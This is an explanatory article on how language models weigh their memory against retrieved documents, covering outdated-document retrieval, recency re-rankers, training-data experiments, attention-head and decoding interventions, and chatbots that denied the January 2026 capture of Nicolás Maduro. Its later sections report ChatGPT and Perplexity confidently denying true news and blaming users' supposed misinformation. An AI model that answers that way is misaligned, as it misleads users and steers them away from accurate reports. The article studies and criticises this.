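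The researchers then tested the attention components with the largest effect on ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. At layer 39, Llama's components accounted for 39% of the effect in the validity task, 36% in the date comparison and 35% in the number comparison. Qwen's seemed more specialised, though their share was small in all three tasks. The models therefore seem to use a general ability to compare values, which fits the results of the fixed-document test. Once the prompt states when a document stopped applying, the model only has to check which of two dates comes first.

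When an outdated document had overturned a correct answer, changing the model's internal state rarely restored it. The researchers copied the state at the last word of the prompt from a run without the document into the run with it. Qwen2.5-7B then preferred the current answer in only 1 of 39 cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 2 of 37. The outdated text was still in the input, and the models could probably read it again as they wrote.

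### Putting newer documents first

A system can also try to keep outdated documents away from the model. Many search systems use a re-ranker, a program that reorders the results before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues built one that gives each document this score:

s = 0.5 × c + 0.5 × r + 0.1 × u

Here c measures how similar the document is to the question, and r is the document's year, scaled from 0 for the oldest in the collection to 1 for the newest. The last term, u, is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about replacing earlier guidance and 0 otherwise.

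Suppose a collection runs from 2005 to 2025. A 2010 document with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.40 + 0.125 = 0.525. A 2025 document with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85 and moves ahead. If the two dates are swapped by mistake, the old document scores 0.90 and the new one 0.475.

In the test, the collection held one current and two outdated documents for each question. The table shows the poisoning rates with plain search and with the re-ranker:

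| Subject and model | Correct dates: plain search | Correct dates: re-ranked | No dates: plain search | No dates: re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% | 75.0% | 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the rates by 4.6 to 10.0 points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Without dates, none of the changes were statistically significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker did worse than plain search, never selecting the current document in any subject.

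Even with correct dates, more than half of the answers still counted as poisoned. This may be partly because the test seems to have included questions that the models would have got wrong without any document, since all the rates match whole numbers out of 100 legal and 87 medical questions. In an earlier, easier version with correct dates on the current document, a recency rule cut poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for Claude.

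The right balance between similarity and age depends on the subject. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) describes a re-ranker that gives recency 30% of the weight and by default halves the recency score every 14 days. After three months, a document keeps about 1% of its recency score. That may suit news, but a legal guide from 2015 and one from 2023 would get almost the same recency score, near zero.

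*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 existing re-rankers on questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with one up-to-date Wikipedia passage and 50 unsuitable ones, many from older versions of the same article. Of the passages that the re-rankers wrongly placed above the right one, 84% to 98% were outdated. An and colleagues take this as a strong bias towards older, more detailed passages, but the share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 50 were outdated.

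They also show that always preferring newer text can hurt. One date-aware method raised a ranking score from 62.4 to 77.8 on questions about changing facts, but lowered it from 60.9 to 40.3 on questions about facts that don't change. An and colleagues searched for better instructions for a re-ranker based on a language model. With the instructions that worked best on changing facts, the re-ranker scored 79.2 on those questions and 59.4 on questions about unchanging facts.

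Outdated documents do less harm when the model can also read a current one. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave three models fixed sets of web pages for 144 questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% correctly when it read only the pages with the right answer, and 64.6% when the researchers added outdated pages. The other two models' accuracy fell by 6.3 and 7.5 percentage points. Re-ranking the pages by date and relevance didn't help any of the three.

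The models did rely on dates, though. Swapping the dates of the outdated and correct pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Websites sometimes create the same problem by republishing old stories under a new date to attract clicks, so the page with the latest date may contain the oldest information.

### When the old document is the right one

A rule that favours the newest document also fails when the question is about the past. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German police officer who ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge was available. The order was unlawful because the amendment that lets the police decide this themselves came into force that August, so a model that applies the current law gets the case wrong.

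Their test has 312 questions on German law. Some turn on amendments made after the models' training, and others on older versions of the law. Their retrieval system reads the date of the events from the question and searches only the versions of the statutes in force on that date. The table shows the share of answers with a fully correct legal conclusion, leaving out the older-law questions that involve several provisions at once:

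| Question type and model | Memory only | Web search | Search filtered by date in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendment, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Recent amendment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% |
| Older law applies, ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Older law applies, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% |
| Older law applies, DeepSeek v3.2 | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% |

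The comparison with web search gives the filtered system an advantage. That system searched the same statutes the researchers had used to generate the questions, and the questions included the date of the events, which users often leave out. But accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed only the date filter, so the filter itself helped.

Each version of a German statute has a recorded start date. Medical advice often changes more gradually, as new trials are published and different bodies revise their guidelines at different times, so the kind of end date that helped Qwen2.5-72B so much may not be recorded in any database.

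An incomplete record can also mislead judges. With a correct record of replaced internet standards, each judge tested by Shah and colleagues caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations, but the judges missed most of those that the record wrongly listed as in force. They did little better when the entry read only "no replacement recorded", which was true. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 6 of the 24 affected citations and GPT-5.5 caught 10. Labelling the entry as an unverified note raised these figures to 18 and 24, but false alarms also returned.

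## How training data and decoding set the balance between memory and text

Models given the same false or outdated passage respond very differently from one another. Some of this variation comes from their training data, and researchers can study it by building datasets and changing one property at a time. Other researchers leave the trained model unchanged and alter how it picks each word.

### Biographies of invented people

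A commercial model's training data mixes everything together, so nobody can trace its behaviour to one feature of that data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, therefore wrote their own. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university and a subject of study. A small model with eight layers learned from texts about half of them. Every 100 training steps, the researchers ran three tests:

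- recall: the model completed a sentence about a person from the training text, with no passage
- reading: it answered from a passage about one of the other people, placed among passages about two more
- conflict: it read a passage about a person from the training text, with the details replaced at random

In the first version of the data, each document described a person once. The model learned to recall facts but never learned to read them from a passage. In the second version, each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. The model could predict a person's second paragraph by looking back at the first, and it learned to read facts from the text before it learned to recall them.

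But this model consistently followed the passage when it conflicted with memory, even though it gave the remembered details a probability of about 99.8% without one. Following the passage was the right behavior for its training data, in which the earlier paragraph had always been correct.

Kim and colleagues then introduced errors by replacing 1% of the details in the first paragraph of each document with random ones. The model still followed passages early in training, but it switched to memory as its recall improved. The switch probably happened because copying the earlier paragraph was now right only 99% of the time, while recall reached about 99.7%. Without the errors, copying is always right, so recall can never be more accurate.

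The errors also caused the model to lose most of its ability to read by the end of training, even for people it had no memory of. It answered only 31.5% of the reading questions correctly.

Making some people much more common than others largely fixed this. The researchers used a Zipf distribution, in which the tenth most common person appears a tenth as often as the most common one. By this rule, the most common 5% of people get about three-quarters of the mentions and the rarest 5% get less than half a percent. The model can't memorise the rare people well, so it has to keep reading. The table gives its reading accuracy at the end of training:

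| Details replaced | Everyone equally common | Some people far more common |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When the training data combined repetition, 1% errors and unequal frequencies, the model behaved much like the commercial models in ClashEval. It answered from memory about the most common people and followed the passage for the rarest, sometimes even when it could have recalled the rare person's details. Without the errors, it went back to following the passage, however confident it was in its memory. The frequencies also had to be only moderately unequal. When they were nearly equal, the model's ability to answer from the passage declined during training, and when they were extremely unequal, it never learned to recall the facts.

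Kim and colleagues infer that developers may be harming their models by removing repetition and errors from the training data. That is a large extrapolation from a model small enough to train on one graphics chip in a few hours. The experiment does show that a model can learn to prefer memory or text depending on how reliable each was during training, without anyone intending it.

The invented world also has the same limit as the experiments that altered passages, because its facts never change. Adding people who move to another city partway through training, with dated paragraphs before and after the move, would test whether a model can learn to tell an update from an error.

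### Real models before and after instruction tuning

To see whether real models develop in the same way, Kim and colleagues tested copies of Pythia and Olmo models saved at different stages of training on questions about capital cities. For the reading test, they made up 100 countries.

As in the small models, the ability to use the text developed before recall. The models followed false capitals in the text early in training but later went back to the true ones. Larger Pythia models ended with a stronger preference for memory. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the controlled experiments, because many things change as a model trains, and capitals are among the most frequently repeated facts on the web.

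Instruction tuning, which means further training on instructions paired with good replies, reversed the preference:

| Model | Gave the remembered capital | Gave the passage's false capital |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, before tuning | 86.8% | 5.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B, after tuning | 18.3% | 77.7% |
| Olmo-7B, before tuning | 55.1% | 38.9% |
| Olmo-7B, after tuning | 21.4% | 71.6% |

Many instruction-tuning examples include a text and ask about it, which probably trains a model to rely on the text over its memory. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2026) compared tuning on examples with and without a text. Models tuned with texts followed the provided text more closely, but stored and used less knowledge of their own. Tuning two models separately and sending each question to the more suitable one worked better overall than tuning a single model on both kinds of example.

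So training a model to be faithful to its documents makes it do worse when the document is bad or missing. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could choose the balance between memory and text. When they tuned their small model on error-free data, it relied less on memory. When they took a model trained on error-free data and tuned it on data with errors, it relied more on memory for the facts it was most confident about. They suggest putting more errors in the tuning data for products that search the open web, and fewer for products that read curated legal or medical databases.

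The advice about medicine is doubtful because even an error-free curated database can be full of outdated recommendations like those in Ahmed and colleagues' test.

Instruction tuning doesn't always make models follow the text, either. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of two recent families of open models on false statements about capitals, sports, authors, companies and languages. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, tuning lowered the rate at which models answered from memory by 12.7 percentage points on average. In Mistral's Ministral-3 family, it raised the rate by 20.9 points in the ordinary assistant version and lowered it by 5.0 points in the version trained to reason. On book authors alone, tuning lowered the rate by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 points in the Ministral-3 assistant of the same size.

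These comparisons have a weakness. The researchers gave every model raw text to continue, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the assistant's reply, and cut off answers after ten tokens (words or pieces of words). Using raw text kept the prompts identical, but an assistant may behave differently in the chat format it was tuned for, and a reasoning model has no room to reason in ten tokens.

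### The effect of a few words

Fouilhé and colleagues built their experiment on one in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). Yu's group put a false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", before a question about Poland's capital. They paired 248 countries with every other country's capital, which made 62,992 prompts. Models gave the remembered capital more often when the country appeared often in the training text, and larger models gave it more often than smaller ones.

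The rerun on 31 models mostly confirmed both patterns. Larger models kept more remembered answers, with a correlation of 0.53 across all the models and kinds of fact. The effect of a country's fame was clear in 17 of the 31 models and absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3 models were reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so even obscure countries may have appeared often enough to be memorized. The researchers also used general word frequencies because Alibaba hasn't released Qwen3's training data, and the two may not match.

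The wording of the question mattered more than either pattern. After the false sentence, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital in 0.0% of cases when the prompt continued with a question and the letter "A:", 71.0% when it continued "The capital of Poland is", and 95.0% when it continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The rise from 71.0% to 95.0% is partly reasonable because "of course" hints at common knowledge, but the rise from 0.0% to 71.0% has no similar justification.

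Irrelevant text also changed the answers. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the false sentence from 29% to 93%. In other model families the same filler often had the opposite effect, lowering the rate by 38.8 percentage points in one Ministral-3 model. Writing the false sentence twice made every Pythia model follow it at least 85% of the time.

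Fouilhé and colleagues also changed the sentence to "The capital of Poland is not London". This cut the rate of answering "London" by 42 points in the largest Pythia model but made little difference in the smallest. At least in small models, some answers counted as following the text apparently just repeat a name that appeared in it.

These swings limit what we can conclude from the figures for Pythia and Olmo. Kim and colleagues used one style of question before and after tuning, and a different style might have made the reversal smaller.

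### Do some attention heads carry memory and others the text?

The attention component in each layer of a model is made up of smaller units called heads. Pythia-1.4B has 384 of them. If some heads supplied remembered answers and others supplied answers from the passage, an engineer could strengthen or weaken the right ones.

Yu and colleagues looked for such heads by estimating how far each one pushed the next word towards the remembered capital or the false one. From 200 sample prompts they picked one "memory head", in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B, and one "in-context head", in layer 19. They then multiplied the memory head's contribution by −0.7, reversing its push. After this change, the model gave the false capital in 88% of the prompts and the remembered one in 4%.

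Turning the model back towards memory was harder. The researchers also warned that the method might not work on other kinds of facts and that the memory head might have other functions, since their analysis suggested that it promoted geographic information in general.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) argued that the conflict arises in the later layers, when the outputs of memory heads and context heads merge. Removing context heads raised the use of memory by 44.0%, and removing memory heads raised the use of the passage by 38.5%.

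Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether the heads keep their roles. They gave Google's Gemma-2B model false capitals in two forms, a single sentence and a fluent paragraph with supporting detail. They switched off one head at a time and measured the change in the probability of the false answer. These are the four heads with the largest effect on the single-sentence prompts:

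| Head switched off | False answer in one sentence | False answer in a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Switching off any of the four made the model more likely to follow a single false sentence. With the paragraph, switching off two of them made it less likely. (The paper labels all four "context heads", but by the earlier definition, a head whose removal helps the false answer is a memory head.)

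A head's effect probably changes with the prompt because the head works on whatever the earlier layers pass to it. This also makes the effect of changing several heads at once unpredictable. When the model read the false paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most useful head raised it to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

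Both findings can be right because they come from different prompts. Yu and colleagues showed that one attention head can decide the answer in a narrow test, and Li and colleagues showed that the head's role may not hold in a longer passage. Real search results are more like the longer passages, so the view that heads have fixed roles is the less reliable guide for a product.

Li and colleagues' own method keeps only attention heads that help on every kind of prompt, and can choose them using as few as four examples. It runs the model twice, saving the outputs of these heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. This can push the model towards memory or towards the text, and the researchers report that it almost completely reversed the model's tendency to follow the false paragraphs. However, the operator has to choose the direction in advance, which requires knowing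 which source is right.

Training also limits how much strengthening the in-context heads can change a model's answers. Kim and colleagues doubled the strength of these heads in two of their small models and tested the models on the people who appeared most often in the training data. The model trained on data without errors followed the passage 81.8% of the time, up from 69.5%. For the model trained on data with 1% errors, the rate rose from 1.8% to only 17.5%.

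### Context-aware decoding

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the decoding rule picks one. Changing this rule can shift the balance between memory and retrieved text without retraining the model or knowing anything about its attention heads.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave the LLaMA model a document saying that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, it still answered "Two". Their remedy, context-aware decoding, runs the model once with the document and once without, and favours whatever the document made more likely:

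score = p(answer | document, question)^(1 + a) / p(answer | question)^a

The program then divides each score by the total so that the scores add up to 1. The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues set a to 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the document contradicts the model's memory.

For the footballer who has changed clubs, suppose the model gives the old club a probability of 0.8 without the article and 0.5 with it, and the new club 0.1 and 0.4. Ordinary decoding would pick the old club even after reading the article. With a = 0.5, the scores are:

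- old club: 0.5^1.5 / 0.8^0.5 = 0.354 / 0.894, or about 0.40
- new club: 0.4^1.5 / 0.1^0.5 = 0.253 / 0.316, or about 0.80

If the remaining 0.1 belongs to a single third answer that the article doesn't affect, its score is 0.10. After division by the total, the new club has 61.8%, the old club 30.5% and the third answer 7.7%. (The real method does this for each token, not for whole answers.)

Suppose the article is an invented rumour and the player hasn't moved. The formula has no term for whether the document is true, so if the rumour changes the probabilities by the same amounts, the scores are the same and the model names the wrong club.

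The method also favors the document most when the model's memory is strongest, even though a strong memory of a fact that can't change is the best reason to distrust a document. Suppose a model gives a player's real birthplace a probability of 0.98 and some other town 0.002, and a false article changes these to 0.5 and 0.4. With a = 0.5, the real birthplace scores 0.36 and the false one 5.66, so the false town wins by about 16 to 1. At this setting, an answer beats its rival if its odds with the document are better than the cube root of its odds without it. The new club's odds without the document are 1 to 8, so with the document it needs only half the old club's probability. The false birthplace needs only 13% of the real one's.

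Shi and colleagues' tests don't show this, because they count the document's answer as correct. One of their question sets, NQ-Swap, uses passages in which Longpre's group swapped names, and the correct answer is the one in the altered passage. LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. On the original questions with unaltered passages, it rose from 23.8% to 34.0%.

FLAN-T5, which had already been instruction-tuned, gained less. Its larger version rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on the altered passages but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the unaltered ones, perhaps because its training had included those questions. If an assistant already follows most documents, pushing it further towards them helps less and does more harm when the documents are wrong.

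The method makes better sense for summaries, because a summary should match the article even when the article is wrong. With the method, LLaMA-30B's score on an automatic check of this match rose from 76.8 to 87.8.

### Adjusting the push case by case

Later methods try to shift the balance between memory and text only when it helps. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) describes CK-PLUG, which has an adjustable setting for how much the model relies on each source. With false passages from three sets of questions, changing this setting moved LLaMA2-7B's memory ratio from 14.9% to 70.3% on average. CK-PLUG can also choose the setting automatically for each case, which helped most when the model did about equally well with and without retrieved text. The wide range shows that the setting works, but not that the automatic mode can recognise a false document, because an operator changed the setting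 by hand.

Tao and Agrawal (2026) argue in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* that this whole family of methods damages answers that were already right. In one of their examples, a model asked when the United States normalised relations with China correctly answered 1 January 1979 from memory, but answered 1978 when given a passage that mentioned "a major announcement in 1978". Context-aware decoding also gave 1978, as did two successors, AdaCAD and CoCoA, which adjust how strongly they favour the passage as they generate the answer.

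In another example, the question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage correctly named Michael Gambon. Ordinary decoding gave Gambon, but all three methods changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. The formula raises the scores of answers whose probability increases, and the probability of an answer that is already likely can't increase much.

Tao and Agrawal's own method chooses between the two runs at each token:

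1. If the document barely changes the probabilities and the model has a clear first choice without it, the program takes that choice.
2. Otherwise, if there is a clear enough first choice with the document, it takes that one.
3. If neither applies, it uses CoCoA.

The third option produced only 1% to 2% of the tokens. The researchers conclude that choosing the right source matters much more than blending the two. Across three open models, adding their rule to an existing method raised accuracy by 7.2 to 41.7 points on purpose-built tests and by 3.9 to 26.9 points on a wider range of tests.

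The purpose-built tests favour the rule. For the passages that should not change the answer, Tao and Agrawal kept only questions that the model had answered correctly and confidently from memory, so keeping the remembered answer was safe. For one of the three models, they also chose the thresholds on the same tests. The prompt told the models to answer "using only the references above", so a model that dropped a correct answer missing from the passage was partly following that instruction.

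The name "no-worse" also overstates the guarantee, because the program is certain to match the closed-book answer only if it picks the memory's choice at every token. In a smaller test with 100 misleading passages, Llama-3.1-8B was right 50% of the time without a passage, 29% with one, and 31% with the new rule. On 100 helpful passages, the figures were 8%, 64% and 62%.

The rule would also fail on the footballer. In the worked example, the article changes the probabilities too little to count as informative, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is below 0.1 and the paper's threshold is 0.3. The old club leads by 0.7 without the article, so the program keeps it, while context-aware decoding would have switched to the new one. If the article had raised the new club's probability to 0.9 and cut the old club's to 0.05, the program would have followed the article. But it would also have followed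 an equally persuasive invented rumour, because the rule measures how much a document changes the model's probabilities, not whether the document is reliable.

All these decoding methods need the model's probabilities with and without the document, which companies that sell access to a model often don't release. Tao and Agrawal therefore couldn't apply their method to GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2, though unhelpful passages also made both models miss some questions they had answered correctly without them.

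## The capture of Nicolás Maduro: when chatbots did not search

Decoding methods can shift the balance between a model's memory and a document only if the model has a document to use. ChatGPT probably did not search on the morning of 3 January 2026 and so had no document to use.

### The test on 3 January

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, early that Saturday and flew him out of the country, according to The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026). A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the technology magazine WIRED asked four products why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because most people use those. The fourth was Perplexity, a search product that advertises "accurate, trusted, and real-time answers to any question". Two of the answers were wrong, and Slashdot's *The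 US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reprints long extracts from them.

- ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and added that Maduro was still in power.
- Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question, and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".
- Claude first cited its knowledge cutoff, then searched the web and found the news.
- Gemini confirmed the capture and gave sources.

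The two correct answers show that a search could already find the news at that hour, so a lack of published reports does not explain why ChatGPT and Perplexity got it wrong.

The word "invaded" was disputable, since the raid lasted hours. A careful answer could have questioned the word and confirmed the capture, but ChatGPT and Perplexity denied both the invasion and the capture.

### The repeat on 5 January

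The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University put WIRED's question to ChatGPT again two days later. This time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The centre's article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), argues that the knowledge cutoff can't have been the real problem. The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a cutoff of September 2024, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained it in two days, so if the cutoff were the limit, the second answer would have been outdated too. The article concludes that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

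The argument rules out retraining, but other things could have changed between the two tests. By 5 January there were two more days of news coverage, which may have made the software more likely to search for Maduro's name. The Tow Center used the same question, but OpenAI could have changed the hidden system prompt that comes before it, or fixed this particular failure. Each test was also a single attempt, so ChatGPT might have searched in only one of them by chance.

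ChatGPT's answers had improved well before the repeat. Some Slashdot readers reported that it answered the exact question correctly that same afternoon. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, tried it a couple of hours after WIRED did. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus writes that OpenAI "had apparently already patched this particular problem". He attributes such fixes to large numbers of people correcting errors behind the scenes. But his only evidence is that the answer had improved, which extra news coverage or chance could also explain.

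If OpenAI did make a fix, it may not have covered other wordings. Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, used different questions in a test published on 5 January. ChatGPT treated the capture as speculative, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. In April, the blog post *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), on In That Howling Infinite, described ChatGPT still denying the capture. This is weak evidence because it is one user's account.

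The Tow Center's conclusion is therefore likely but unproven for ChatGPT. The best evidence for it is the comparison with Claude and Gemini, which were asked the same question on the same morning. But without a record of ChatGPT's searches, we can't rule out that it searched and the search failed or returned old pages. Asking the question many times that morning, with search forced on in half the attempts, would have settled the matter.

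The conclusion fits Perplexity less well. Its answer referred to late 2025, so it may have searched and found old pages. Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the query as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system uses less computing power on flagged questions, which could produce an answer from old data. Nobody outside the company can check this, because AI companies don't disclose how they route questions. If the dramatic subject caused the flag, the same filter could wrongly flag questions about other surprising news.

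### Why a denial is worse than "I don't know"

When a question assumes something that contradicts a model's memory, the world may have changed or the user may be mistaken. ChatGPT couldn't tell which from memory, but it answered as though it knew the user was mistaken. It blamed the supposed mistake on "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation", and suggested that people had confused sanctions or criminal charges with military action. Perplexity suggested that any claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

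These replies gave the user a reason to distrust accurate reports, whereas "I don't know" would have sent the user elsewhere for the answer. The explanation was also believable, because fake pictures were circulating. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that some viral images of the arrest came from Google's AI tools, although the arrest was real.

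Perplexity's answer was partly false, although CJR calls it technically accurate because it mentions late 2025. The date applies only to the claim that Maduro was president. The claim that he had not been captured in an invasion was undated and false.

A question is some evidence that its premise is true. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to American forces having captured Maduro since its cutoff, and people are 100 times as likely to ask why it happened if it did happen. The question then raises the probability to about 50%. If a popular hoax also prompts people to ask, so that they are only ten times as likely to ask if the capture happened, the probability is about 9%. Even at 9%, the model should search before denying the capture.

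A chatbot can also be right to reject a question's premise. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot rejected that premise, and on average the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

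The monastery question has the same form as WIRED's. A chatbot that rejected every surprising premise without searching would get all of NPR's questions right and fail the one about Maduro's capture. To measure whether chatbots check before they deny a premise, a test needs both true and false premises about equally surprising events.

### What makes a model search

Search decisions are easier to study across many questions than through single news events. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 on general knowledge. A news question might be which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on a given day, and a general one might be which agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question included the option "Not enough information to answer".

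They tested five products, each with its own company's search tool, but could measure searches plausibly for only three. For the news questions, they compared those containing a time word, such as "2025" or "recent", with those that had none:

| Product | Searched: news question with a time word | Searched: news question without one | Searched: general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 1% |
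| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 1% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | 0% |

When a model appears to recognise the limits of its knowledge, it is therefore partly reacting to the wording of the question. WIRED's question contained no date or word like "latest", and models more often answer such questions without searching.

Mistral Small was right on 38 of the 39 news questions for which it searched. It did not search on 152 others, and on 90 of those it chose "Not enough information to answer", although its search tool could have found the information. Claude did better in its reply to WIRED, where it cited its cutoff and then searched.

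The instructions may explain some of this. Pathirage and Srijomkwan told the models to search only if the user asked for current information or the fact was obscure, but GPT-5 mini never received this instruction because of a programming mistake. Grok did receive it and still searched on most of the news questions, so the instruction can't fully explain Mistral's results.

The news questions also differ from the Maduro case because they mostly concerned details the models had never learned, whereas ChatGPT's memory contained a definite but outdated answer about who governed Venezuela. A model may be less likely to search when it already has an answer.

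*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tests a situation closer to this one. Its latest experiments, from August 2026, include 288 questions about facts that changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. The models could search up to twice and often did, but were right only 61% to 71% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 66%, compared with 88% when it used a separate Google search system. Most failures came from poor search queries and poor choice of sources. Searching therefore doesn't guarantee a current answer, and agents can also search mainly for information that confirms their memory. Kale's questions included words like "currently", so they don't show how often models would search without such a hint.

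### Instructions and habits

Developers can tell a model when to search, but such instructions have a limited effect. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations to four models through the companies' programming interfaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web in response to 825 of them, Grok-4.3 to 766, DeepSeek-v4-flash to 584 and GPT-5.3-chat to 140.

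The researchers had picked the messages so that 500 had originally led ChatGPT to search. GPT-5.3-chat therefore did not search on at least 360 of those 500. Some of the original searches may have been unnecessary, and the ChatGPT app may behave differently from the API.

The researchers then swapped the search instructions of three OpenAI models, using system prompts that outsiders had extracted and published. The table shows the number of messages, out of 1,000, for which each model searched:

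| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | With GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | With o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

The instructions for o4-mini tell it to check who the current president is even when the user only wants a picture of him, and to "err on the side of over-browsing". When GPT-5.3-chat was given these instructions, it searched in response to only 29 more messages. Its own instructions already list news and government office-holders among the reasons to search, yet it searched the least. The differences between the models must come mostly from their training, so a company can't reliably fix missed searches by rewriting the prompt.

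Searching did not always improve the answers, though. On the messages for which GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, it averaged 3.50 out of 5 for factual accuracy with search and 2.81 without. Claude averaged 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. Another language model gave these scores, which came within one point of the typical human score only 67% of the time. If that model relied on its own memory, it may also have given up-to-date answers lower scores.

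Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising when they don't need to search, because their answers scored higher on messages where they didn't search. But those messages may have been easier. GPT-5.3-chat answered 860 messages without searching, and only forcing it to search for them would show how many of those answers a search would have improved.

### Five questions in September 2026

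Some chatbots still gave outdated answers eight months after the Maduro test. In September 2026, Tom's Guide asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five questions about recent events and products for its article *Think your AI chatbot is up to date*. ChatGPT got all five right, Gemini four and Claude two.

Claude said the iPhone 17 was Apple's newest, although Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro. But it correctly said that Spain had won the World Cup in July, and it described a new feature of iOS 27. The article calls the model Claude 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out in February, so the World Cup result and the iOS 27 feature almost certainly came from newer text. The iPhone answer could have come from memory or from an old web page. Tom's Guide had search turned on but doesn't report which answers used it.

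Claude also did worse than ChatGPT here, though it had done better in January. A few questions asked on one day can show that a product fails, but they are a poor way to rank products.

### Expected behaviour or a product defect?

WIRED called the wrong answers about Maduro "expected behavior", since a model's training data ends at its cutoff, and reminded readers that chatbots are likely to be "stuck in the past". CJR objected that this makes users responsible for a routing decision they can't see or control. It argued that if a company advertises real-time search and the product doesn't use it for a simple news question, that is "a product defect".

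CJR's argument is stronger than WIRED's description, which is accurate for a model without search. People were using products that could search, and two competing products answered the same question correctly that morning. CJR's argument applies most clearly to Perplexity, which promises content from the web in real time. OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", so ChatGPT's failure to search was a mistake but did not literally break that promise.

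Marcus attributes the errors to the technology itself, because language models on their own are "inevitably stuck in the past". This explains why ChatGPT's memory was wrong, but not why Claude and Gemini, which are also built on language models, got the answer right.

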